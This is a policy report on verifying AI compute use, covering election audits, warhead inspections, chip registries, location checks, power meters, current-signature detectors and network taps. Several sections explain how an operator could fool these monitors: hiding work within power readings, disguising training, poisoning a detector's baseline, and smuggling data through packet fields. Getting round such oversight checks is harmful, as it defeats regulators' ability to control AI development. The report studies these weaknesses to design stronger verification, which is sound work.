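Paper ballots are only useful as a check if somebody looks at them, and counting them all by hand is slow. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials check a random sample instead. They first choose the risk limit, which is the largest acceptable chance that the audit would confirm a wrong result, and use it and the margin of victory to calculate the sample size. They then select the ballots, often by rolling ten-sided dice in public, and compare each one with the machine's reading of it. If the sample doesn't provide enough evidence for the result, they check more ballots, continuing to a full recount if necessary.

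The samples can be small. *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann, 2021) gives the example of Kenya's 2017 presidential election, which had 15.6 million votes and a margin of 1.4 million. An audit with a risk limit of 1 percent could have needed just 166 ballots.

A simplified calculation shows why. Moving one vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two, so at least 700,000 ballots, or 4.5 percent, would have to be wrong for the true result to be a tie. The chance that *n* random ballots include none of the wrong ones is about 0.955ⁿ, which falls to 1 percent at around 100 ballots. The full method is more conservative and requires 166. The sample size depends on the margin and hardly at all on the number of voters. With a margin of 1 percent, only one ballot in 200 would have to be wrong, so the simplified calculation gives a sample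 of about 920 ballots.

Dalela and colleagues suspected that voters would find such numbers unconvincing. In March 2021 they showed 105 US residents an imaginary election with about three million votes and asked whether a risk-limiting audit would increase their confidence in the result. They then told them how many ballots the audit would examine, between 51 and 2,372 depending on the margin, and asked again.

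| Response | Before seeing the sample size | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit would increase confidence | 70% | 44% |
| Audit would not increase confidence | 17% | 45% |

A third of the participants switched from a positive to a negative answer. The median participant had said beforehand that officials should check 6.9 percent of the ballots, or around 200,000. Only 5 of the 83 people who gave a usable number chose one as low as the method required.

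This is a serious warning for compute verification, which will often rely on random samples too. However, participants in the experiment learned that the sample size depended on the margin and that the auditors were "99% certain" of the outcome, but not why so few ballots were enough. The "99% certain" wording was also slightly wrong, because a 1 percent risk limit describes how often the audit would miss a wrong result, not the probability that this particular result is right. It is unknown whether the Kenyan calculation above would have changed participants' minds.

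### Who runs the audit, and how people hear about it

Other experiments suggest that people judge audits partly by things unrelated to the method. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans for *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* One experiment varied several features of an election audit at once, including its size, its findings, who ran it and how officials reported it. Who ran the audit and how officials announced the results affected confidence more than the number of errors did, unless the errors were exceptionally large.

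A trusted auditor may matter more than a method people can follow, which complicates the argument for simplicity. This applies more to domestic regulation than to relations between rivals, who may have no auditor they both trust. Reassuringly for regulators, an honest report of small errors did little damage.

How officials present an audit also seems to matter. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to see a graphic about a real audit or one about recycling. Every version of the audit graphic increased confidence in elections in the place that held the audit, but not in elections elsewhere. If compute audits work the same way, a convincing check of one AI company will do little to increase confidence in its competitors.

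Requiring audits may not by itself raise public confidence. *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence in Election Results*, a thesis at Emory University, found that audit requirements were a poor predictor of voters' confidence. One possible reason is that few voters see the results in a usable form. *Election Transparency*, by Case, Atkeson and colleagues, notes that officials who use audit results at all tend to publish either dense tables or very little.

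All these studies measured confidence, which is different from understanding. A person who understood a badly designed audit ought to lose confidence in it. An AI company could use an attractive graphic to raise confidence in a weak check, and a regulator that measured only public confidence would count this as a success.

### Ballots that voters can verify with cryptography

Some voting systems let each voter repeat part of the check. In an *end-to-end verifiable* system, voters can confirm that their own vote is in the count, and outsiders can check the total, without anyone learning how a particular person voted. *From Error to Error*, by Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, examines why people had trouble with three of these systems. Participants could not cast a vote 42 percent of the time and could not verify it 53 percent of the time.

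The figures come from an experiment with 37 adults in Houston. Each participant filled in a 27-contest ballot on all three systems, in varying order, and knew in advance that verification would follow. Helios runs in a web browser and encrypts the ballot before the voter submits it. Prêt à Voter uses paper ballots with the candidates in random order, and the voter detaches and shreds the list of names. Scantegrity II uses a special pen that reveals a code in each marked bubble, which the voter can copy down and look up online.

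People made few mistakes in choosing candidates, but many missed a later step, and some left believing they had voted when they hadn't. Nine participants tried to copy all 27 Scantegrity codes, and one got them all right. Many conventional systems the same laboratory had tested earlier had completion rates of 100 percent.

A small laboratory study of first-time users can't predict failure rates in a real election, where voters could ask for help. It also does not show that cryptography has to be difficult to use. Security researchers, usability specialists and election officials later developed STAR-Vote together, testing it repeatedly with users, and it proved easier to use than all three systems. Still, a voter can follow every instruction on the screen without understanding what the encrypted receipt proves or why the system would catch a fraud.

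The experiment is more relevant to an official who operates a verification tool a few times a year than to the public. If the tool doesn't clearly show that a check is incomplete, some officials will report a check that never took place. The experiment's failure rates don't transfer directly to compute verification, because citizens won't rerun training jobs.

### Warhead inspections

Arms-control researchers call the pass/fail machine for nuclear warheads an *information barrier*. One type tests for an agreed property, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Another compares the object's radiation with a template recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, so somebody has to store the template safely.

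A check is intelligible only if people can see how the device reaches its answer, however simple the display. An inspector could understand what a green light means and still have no way of knowing whether it would have turned red for a fake.

#### The 1970s processor

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser found that the teams behind most earlier projects had praised simplicity but used fairly complex equipment. One device ran on a version of Windows, and their own previous prototype ran on Linux. They built their new prototype around an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, and an H100 GPU has about 19 million times as many.

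Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such an old chip. It has so little capacity that hiding a second program in it would be extremely difficult, and its makers in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor for a type of inspection that nobody had designed yet. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its whole circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so an inspector's expert has a reference to compare it with.

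The calculation is also simple. The device sorts the gamma rays it detects into twelve energy ranges and compares each count *M* with the template's count *T*:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*

If the template has 400 counts in one range and the object gives 440, that range adds 40² ÷ 400 = 4 to the total. The total should be low for a genuine object and high for a different one. The prototype measured a cobalt source 150 times, then another 150 times with a weak caesium source added to represent a fake. Each measurement took two to three minutes, and the two sets of totals were clearly separate. Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark at 100 for the test. In a real inspection the parties would have to negotiate the mark, since a stricter one catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine warheads.

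The experiment shows that a very simple computer is enough, at least with laboratory sources, but not that a nuclear power would accept the device. A host could swap the old chip for a modern lookalike, so Kütt and Glaser want to X-ray chips or confirm their age. The idea has a narrow use in compute verification. A 6502 could never rerun a training step, but it could compare two hashes and light a lamp if they differed.

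#### The UK–Norway exercises

Good equipment is also of little use to inspectors who don't understand the place they are inspecting. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a December 2010 exercise in which Norwegians played inspectors visiting a British nuclear weapons site. The British hosts, who had been told to put security first, withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. They also described the building ambiguously, which led to misunderstandings about its purpose.

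As a result, the inspectors could not tell whether material might leave by another route, whether their seals would work on the containers or whether the host could fool the radiation detector. They left without a suitable inspection plan. The two governments concluded that hosts and inspectors should agree on procedures and define site-specific terms beforehand. An AI inspector also needs definitions of the terms a data-centre operator uses, such as "cluster", "job" and "idle".

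The two countries also jointly built an information barrier that tests whether the ratio of two types of plutonium is above an agreed level. They wrote its software both in a high-level programming language and in code much closer to the processor's instructions, to investigate which version would be easier to authenticate. They tested the device on plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and improved it afterwards, but they describe it as a research tool and expect difficulties using it in real inspections.

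A study of student exercises with King's College London distinguishes *confidence*, a judgement based on evidence, from *trust*, a belief about the other side's intentions. People often confuse the two. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in them for confidence in the process. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a US–UK exercise in 2010 and 2011 that showed how easily participants' shared confidence could be disrupted.

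### Six design rules

Elections and warhead inspections suggest six rules for a compute check that outsiders can follow. The evidence behind them is uneven.

| Rule | Example for compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim in one sentence, including what it leaves out | "These 100,000 declared chips did no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026; we did not search for others" | Indirect: ambiguous descriptions misled the inspectors in the UK–Norway exercise |
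| Use few parts | Compare two hashes on a small, separate device | Suggestive: complex information barriers failed to win acceptance, but the simple one is still a prototype |
| Let each side inspect the parts | Open designs, with spare units for each side to take apart | Practical experience in arms control; no controlled comparison |
| Publish the method | Publish how inspectors choose and rerun samples | Little evidence that it helps the public directly; the German court doubted it |
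| State the error rate | "If 1 percent of the records were false, we would have missed it 5 percent of the time" | Mixed: small reported errors did little harm, but small sample sizes reduced confidence |
| Say what failure looks like and what happens next | A mismatch triggers a second rerun, then a wider inspection | Direct evidence of the need: voters who had failed to vote believed they had succeeded |

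Publishing the method is still worthwhile because it lets independent experts repeat the check and warn everyone else, even if ordinary people may not gain much from reading it. The error rate needs more care. Hiding it would be dishonest, and a sample size that leaked later would probably do more harm than one published at the start. It is sensible to publish the error rate with an explanation of why a small sample is enough, although nobody has shown that the explanation works.

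The rules can also conflict. Publishing the full design of a monitoring device may reveal weaknesses to a prover that wants to cheat, and using an independent meter for software independence adds a part. An extra part is usually worth having if people can understand it on its own and it can expose a fault in something they can't understand.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether the public, legislators or regulators understand a compute-verification scheme, or any other method of AI verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's overview of verification options mentions none. Claims that the public would find a particular scheme "transparent" are therefore guesses or, at best, based on analogies with elections and arms control.

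Even in elections the evidence is limited, though researchers there have begun to gather it. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Election Audits* (2023) calls the research on auditing vote counts "surprisingly thin". The Center for Civic Design's *Innovation for accessible and secure voting* (2024) reviews existing work on how voters understand new voting systems, including cryptographic ones. For its *Messaging Research Study* (2024), the nonprofit Verified Voting combined eight focus groups, a survey of 800 likely voters and a two-week online discussion with local election officials.

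A similar study of compute verification would cost little compared with any of the hardware in the previous section. Researchers could show people several versions of the regulator's announcement about the 300 reruns and ask whether it means the company has no secret data centre. The correct answer is no, and the share of legislators who gave it would be a better measure of a scheme's intelligibility than any rating of how much they trusted it.

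## Counting, locating and metering chips

The easiest checks to explain treat an AI chip as an ordinary piece of equipment that has a serial number, sits in a building and uses electricity. Most of these checks help search for hidden compute, and a few also test what the declared chips were doing.

### Registries and inspections

A *chip registry* lists chips by serial number, with the owner and location of each. Without such a list, an inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips but can't tell whether any are missing.

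US records of exported chips do not amount to a registry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the export controls meant to keep advanced AI chips out of China and some other countries. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), BIS knows from licence applications and export filings how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many it still has. The exception is data centres with a special pre-approval, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

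Paperwork is a poor substitute for a registry because chips change hands. Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders such as Dell, and some through distributors that supply many small resellers. An auditor could follow a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald think this is practical only for direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, since tracing resales would require access to foreign companies' records. People can also forge documents.

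On-site inspection is stronger. The company sends the inspectors its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. The inspectors count the chips and check the serial numbers of a random sample. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 300 would probably include at least one of them, by the same arithmetic as for reruns. This assumes that the serial numbers are genuine. A 2026 US indictment alleges that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas with copied labels for inspectors after shipping the real servers to China. Inspectors therefore also need to test that the equipment works.

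Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. The checks differ considerably in what a verifier learns from them, as eight of the ten illustrate.

| Check | What the verifier learns | What remains open | Effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Whether the paper trail is consistent | Forged papers and most resales | Low |
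| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building that day | What the chips do; where they go later | High |
| Remote video inspection | What the camera shows | Whether someone staged or generated the video | Medium |
| Random return request, asking the owner to send back a chosen chip at short notice | Whether the owner still has that chip | What the chip was doing | High |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | Chips in transit or storage | High |
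| Identity check on the buyer | Who is buying, and who owns the buyer | What happens after the sale | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Whether the declaration is plausible | What the buyer really runs | Low |
| Audit of a cloud company's allocations | How much capacity each customer received | What each customer ran | Medium |

Registries and inspection rules usually apply only to sites above a certain size. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that a developer could spread a large training run over many smaller sites, so a verifier that looks only for large sites could miss it.

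### Confirming that chips are off

A chip without power can't compute, regardless of its software or its owner's records. An inspector can watch staff disconnect the racks, then seal the cables and leave a meter on the power supply. The verifier has to trust the seals and the meter, and to know that the disconnected machines are real, but doesn't have to trust the chip maker or read any code.

This method is simple, but the prover loses all the work the chips would have done. Switching off 100,000 chips for a month removes about 73 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the 69 million needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the month costs the owner $146 million. Few companies would accept that unless a law or treaty required a pause.

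Owners give up much less by disconnecting chips that they say are idle anyway. The company in the first section that reported its 100,000 chips as idle for 30 percent of the year left 263 million GPU-hours unexplained. It could account for many of those hours by disconnecting a third of its racks whenever demand was low and letting a meter record the disconnection. It couldn't bring the chips back instantly, but it would lose no paid work.

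### Finding a chip by the speed of its reply

*Location verification* estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers a message. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a reply comes back after one millisecond, the signal covered at most 200 km in both directions together, so the chip is at most 100 km away. A check has four steps:

1. A *landmark server*, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number.
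2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
3. The server measures the delay and multiplies it by 100 km per millisecond. The result is the radius of a circle around the server, and the chip is somewhere inside.
4. The verifier compares the circle with the chip's location in the registry.

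Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. It replies to the server in 5 milliseconds, which puts it within 500 km of Singapore if the signal travels through fibre. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away. A reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds through fibre, and 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light in empty space. The chip is therefore not in China, whatever type of cable carries the signal.

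A reply after 25 milliseconds would be much less informative, because the circle would have a radius of 2,500 km and include both Kuala Lumpur and Hainan. The chip might be in China, or the network might be slow. Congestion and winding cable routes make chips seem farther away than they are, but nothing makes a signal arrive early. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, as long as nobody has copied its key, but a slow reply is only a reason to investigate.

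Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that GPS signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

#### What it would cost and how well it would work

Early estimates of the cost were very low. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would only need to update the software built into its chips.

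*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial", and concludes that location checks would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET prefers signal-delay checks to video inspections and other ways of locating chips. It thinks they would scale better than physical inspections, but still wants physical inspections to follow up the leads.

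CSET expects location verification to be accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour. It also doesn't show who is using a chip, which matters because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

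Avellar and Grunewald rate the same method as highly effective. The two judgements are compatible if the aim is to find chips that have crossed a distant border. Under an agreement that limits training, a location check would mainly keep the registry up to date, and inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

#### Nvidia's tool

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said the purpose was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The free tool combines data from servers with signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Customers can use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have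 and where they are.

Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count cited earlier. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The signed statements that the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

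A regulator that used this tool would have to trust Nvidia, which profits from selling the chips it would track. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers instead, to avoid this conflict of interest. CSET also wants one body to know the intended location of every chip, even after several sales, since otherwise nobody would notice that a chip was in the wrong place.

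#### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon make checks like this compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. Commerce could choose signal-delay checks, on-site audits or another option. According to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, it must not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

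The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia's announcement seventeen days later makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend.

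Rehman, who writes as a layperson, rightly points out that the bill's "periodic" audits could follow a fixed timetable, which would let owners prepare for each visit. Inspectors learn much more from visits that are random or at very short notice.

By 9 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing, but both chambers still had to hold final votes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed adding the act and other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that negotiators released a text of the defence bill containing the act on 8 December.

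### What an electricity meter can show

A meter on a data centre's power supply is outside the chips and doesn't depend on the prover's software. Since every operation uses energy, a regulator might hope to calculate the amount of computing by dividing the total energy by the energy per operation.

This doesn't work well, because energy per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on the A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. The figure depended mainly on the number format, but also on the data. The same amount of energy could therefore correspond to one amount of work or to 25 times as much.

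They express the resulting uncertainty as β, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record cannot exclude. It is a fraction of the most work the machine could have done in the same period in the number format it declared. They assume that the meter is accurate and that some other check has confirmed that the declared work took place. β is then the smaller of two limits:

- Energy limit: *h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ *c* + *b*
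- Capacity limit: (1 − *h*) × γ

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity the declared work takes up. The terms *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the most and least energy a declared operation might use, and *c* is the least a hidden one might use. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the power a chip draws when idle, and γ is how many times faster hidden work could run than declared work if the hidden work used a faster number format.

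The energy limit on hidden work exists because the regulator has to accept any energy reading that honest work could produce. If the declared work used less energy than it might have, the difference could have powered hidden work. The capacity limit exists because hidden work also needs free time on the machine. More declared work raises the energy limit and lowers the capacity limit, so the most work can be hidden when the two limits are equal.

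On the A100, once the regulator has confirmed the declared number format, *r*₁ is 2.19, *r*₀ is 1.10 and *c* is 0.51 picojoules, while *b* is about 0.26 and γ is 2. The limits meet when declared work fills 42 percent of the machine:

- Energy limit: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16
- Capacity limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

A β of 1.16 means that a machine could do more undeclared work than its full declared capacity while its meter reading showed no sign of cheating, so the reading would be almost useless to a regulator as a cap on computing.

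The true figure may be lower, because the formula assumes that every condition favours the cheater at once, which may never happen in a real job. To measure how much work can be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with extra work hidden in it. The hidden work reached 0.41 of capacity. The worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is too large for a regulator to ignore.

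Adding other checks and assumptions reduces β considerably.

| What the regulator has or assumes, each row adding to the last | β |
|---|---|
| A power meter and confirmation of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Reruns of the declared work to measure its energy use, with the chip's clock speed known | 0.34 |
| An assumption that hidden work resembles one of two language-model calculations measured in the study | 0.071 |
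| An assumption that the chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

With a β of 0.059, a regulator could rule out hidden work larger than about 6 percent of the machine's capacity. That limit is less reassuring at a larger site. If the one-chip figure held for each of 100,000 A100s, which the experiment does not establish, the regulator could not rule out about 5.8 × 10²⁵ hidden operations over a year, which is below California's threshold but nearly six times the EU's. With a β of 1.16, the figure would be about 1.1 × 10²⁷, above both thresholds.

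No regulator could reach 0.059 today, because nobody has a deployable way to confirm a chip's clock speed from outside. Without one, β stays at about 1 even if the regulator reruns the declared work. The last two rows are assumptions about how a cheater would behave, which might be wrong. All the measurements also come from a single chip model and its built-in energy counter rather than a separate meter.

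The formula also shows why switching a chip off is better evidence that it did no work than leaving it idle. If a company leaves a chip on but declares that it did nothing, *h* is zero and β is 0.26, so the company could use up to about a quarter of the chip's capacity without the power record revealing it. A disconnected chip draws no power, so any reading above zero would be suspicious.

### Recognising declared work by its current

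Total energy is a poor measure of how much computing took place, but the pattern of a chip's electric current over time can reveal a change in the kind of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip was idle for some of that time and otherwise trained a small language model, ran inference on it or did unrelated work. In some recordings, one of five strategies disguised the training.

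Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. Two 2026 studies that Kimpson cites reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy this way, but in one of them detection fell to 43 percent against a disguise that the detector had not learned. Kimpson's detector learned only what the declared work looks like, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything else.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, disguised or not. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, and it typically did so within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

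This is impressive for a sensor that needs no access to the chip's software, but at one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate during inference is also uncertain, since only 28 minutes of the continuous test were declared inference. Those minutes produced no alarms, which is still consistent with a rate as high as six an hour. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared, since the detector reacted to harmless non-AI work almost as it did to training.

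The detector's reliability depends on the recordings of declared work it learns from. If they leave out a permitted activity, the detector raises obvious false alarms. When Kimpson left out idling, it was in alarm during 99.97 percent of declared idle time. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recordings, the detector can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. In one test, detection of the best-hidden training fell to zero when training made up only about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold.

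Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip while they record it. From time to time, they would also have to run known training jobs that are as hard to spot as the ones they worry about, to confirm that the detector still reacts. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so larger systems are still untested. Its disguises also did not adapt to the detector.

### Ease of explanation and strength

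Most people would understand the basic power check if it were compared to a household electricity bill, but they might trust it too much. "The meter matches the company's declaration" sounds like a clearance, yet with a β of 1.16, a match rules out very little. A regulator that reduces β to 0.059 has to explain reruns, clock speeds and its assumptions about what a cheater would compute. The current detector performed better than the basic meter, but a regulator defending one of its alarms in court would have to justify a statistical model and the recordings behind it.

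Location checks are easy to explain and physically sound because it is easier to establish where a chip is than what it is computing. A five-millisecond reply rules out Hainan, and a journalist can repeat the multiplication. The regulator only has to add, in the same sentence as the result, that it does not know what the chip was computing or for whom.

Disconnecting chips avoids the trade-off between simplicity and strength, but the chips can't be used for computing while disconnected. It is therefore the natural first request for any capacity a company reports as unused. A company that keeps those chips powered on should have to explain why, since the meter alone leaves up to a quarter of their capacity unverified.

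## Checking declared workloads without a chip both sides trust

Most companies will want to keep their chips running, so a verifier needs a way to test what the chips computed. The most direct test is to rerun a sample of the work. But neither side will rely on a computer the other built, so it is hard to find a machine for the rerun (see the section on trust). Cankaya proposed a way around this in June 2026, in the working paper from which this report took its worst case of two rival governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, published the paper as a draft and asked specialists to point out its mistakes.

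The agreement Cankaya has in mind might allow only approved models and ban certain uses of them, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Totals of compute can't show whether a company obeys rules like these, so the design records enough to identify each job. Cankaya wants governments to be able to install it in existing data centres within weeks or months, in principle using parts already on sale.

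### Network taps

A *network tap* copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Other industries already use taps. For example, the operator of the German stock exchange installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares two places to put network taps in an AI data centre. The cables to the outside world carry customers' requests, the model's answers and administrators' commands. This traffic is fairly light and leaves the building at only a few points. The cables inside the building carry far more data, mostly half-finished calculations passing between chips. Taps there could record training directly, but they would probably have to sample the traffic because there is too much to copy in full. Some internal cables are copper, which is much harder to tap than glass fibre. Cankaya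 expects taps for copper to need at least a year of development before manufacturing could begin.

The design therefore relies mainly on taps on the outside cables. This only works if the servers have no other way to communicate, so the site needs cameras, guards, and sensors for radio signals and sound. If the chips only do inference, the monitored group can be as small as a few hundred chips. A training run needs either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the internal cables as well.

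### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The recording stage applies to all traffic, including this request:

1. The request reaches a group of AI servers through a glass-fibre cable, and the summary goes back the same way. The verifier's tap copies both, mixed in with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap hashes the copied traffic in batches. It has no way to tell where one request ends and the next begins.
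3. The hashes leave the building, and the traffic itself does not. The company receives an identical copy of the hashes, and both sides store them.
4. The company computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent out nothing else.
5. The company keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a *manifest*, a list stating which hashes belong to which job.

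The hashes work as the commitments described in the first section. Months later, the verifier can test any part of the record:

6. The verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to an isolated checking room inside the company's building.
7. The company supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the matching manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the job.
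8. The room holds at least three sets of computers. The company trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each set confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, reassembles the customer's request and runs the model on it again.
9. Each set then applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model was on the approved list and whether the customer was using it for something forbidden.
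10. If all the sets reach the same result, a short report goes to both sides. If everything was in order, the report might contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

The contract and the model stay in the building throughout, and nobody on the verifier's staff reads either of them.

Suppose the company was secretly training a model but wrote in its manifest that the servers were answering customers. The hashes already fix the traffic that went in and out. When the verifier picks some of the hashes, the company has to produce traffic that matches them, and a rerun of the declared job has to generate the same outgoing traffic. If the company invented customer requests, they would not match the hashes. If it handed over the real traffic, the hashes would match, but rerunning the declared job would not reproduce the outgoing traffic.

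### The parts both sides can inspect

Both sides need to trust only a few components, and none contains a processor. The most important is the *optical splitter*, which divides the light in one glass fibre between two. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer melts the glass cores of two fibres together. An inspector can examine the joint under a microscope, and the splitter has no software or circuitry in which to hide anything.

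A one-way link (a *data diode*) lets light through in one direction and blocks it in the other. Cankaya suggests extra precautions, such as a receiver with no laser, so that it cannot send light back. The company can also put a splitter on the link and watch for any light coming back. Both sides should be able to unplug these parts without warning and take them to a laboratory.

A splitter shows the company every bit that the verifier's device sends, but the device could also hide information in the exact timing or colour of the light. To prevent this, the company converts the signal to electricity and resends it with its own laser and different timing. The company could change the message when resending it, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

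### Replacing a shared chip with cross-checks

If the two sides shared one checking computer, both would have to trust its design, its factory and everyone who handled it afterwards. With separate computers, neither side has to trust the other's. The company sees everything that leaves, so a backdoor in the verifier's computer can't send secrets out unnoticed. If a backdoor in the company's computer approved a false record, the verifier's computer would give a different result and the room would release nothing. With three results, investigators would also know which one differed from the other two.

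Each side still has to trust its own computer, the mathematics of hashing, the simple optical parts and the people guarding the site. It no longer has to trust a chip maker, the chip maker's signing keys or a jointly supervised factory. The design depends more on physical security than attestation does, but both governments already know how to inspect guards and cables.

Cross-checking fails if the computers share a flaw, so they need to come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible. This is difficult for running a large model because few companies make advanced AI chips. Cankaya proposes splitting the job. Each side builds a small, simple computer that it trusts and connects it to a powerful commercial chip that it doesn't trust. The small computer sends the chip the inputs, then compares the chip's answer with the one the company claims to have obtained. It withholds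 the claimed answer from the chip because a rigged chip could otherwise repeat that answer without doing the calculation.

A small leak would still be possible if the verifier's computer were set up to give a wrong result. The room would then release nothing, which could reveal one yes-or-no answer about the company's secrets. The two sides would have to agree on how many such failures to tolerate before investigating.

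### The gateway device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the recording stage in more detail. A gateway between the data centre and the outside world hashes the contents of all traffic, as in the working paper, but also rewrites parts of the traffic as it passes.

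Network messages contain fields that the sender can fill almost freely, such as the starting number for counting the data in a connection, and a company could use them to smuggle information past the tap. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule, so their timing reveals much less.

If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each side commits to a string of ones and zeros, and then both reveal their strings. The combined string has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the company's string is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side picks at random, the other can't steer the result. Both sides can then use splitters to check that the gateway used the right numbers.

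The working paper covers the whole process, but the gateway only does the recording, and a separate facility does the reruns. The gateway also handles live traffic, so a fault in it could disrupt service to customers, whereas a tap that only splits the light would not.

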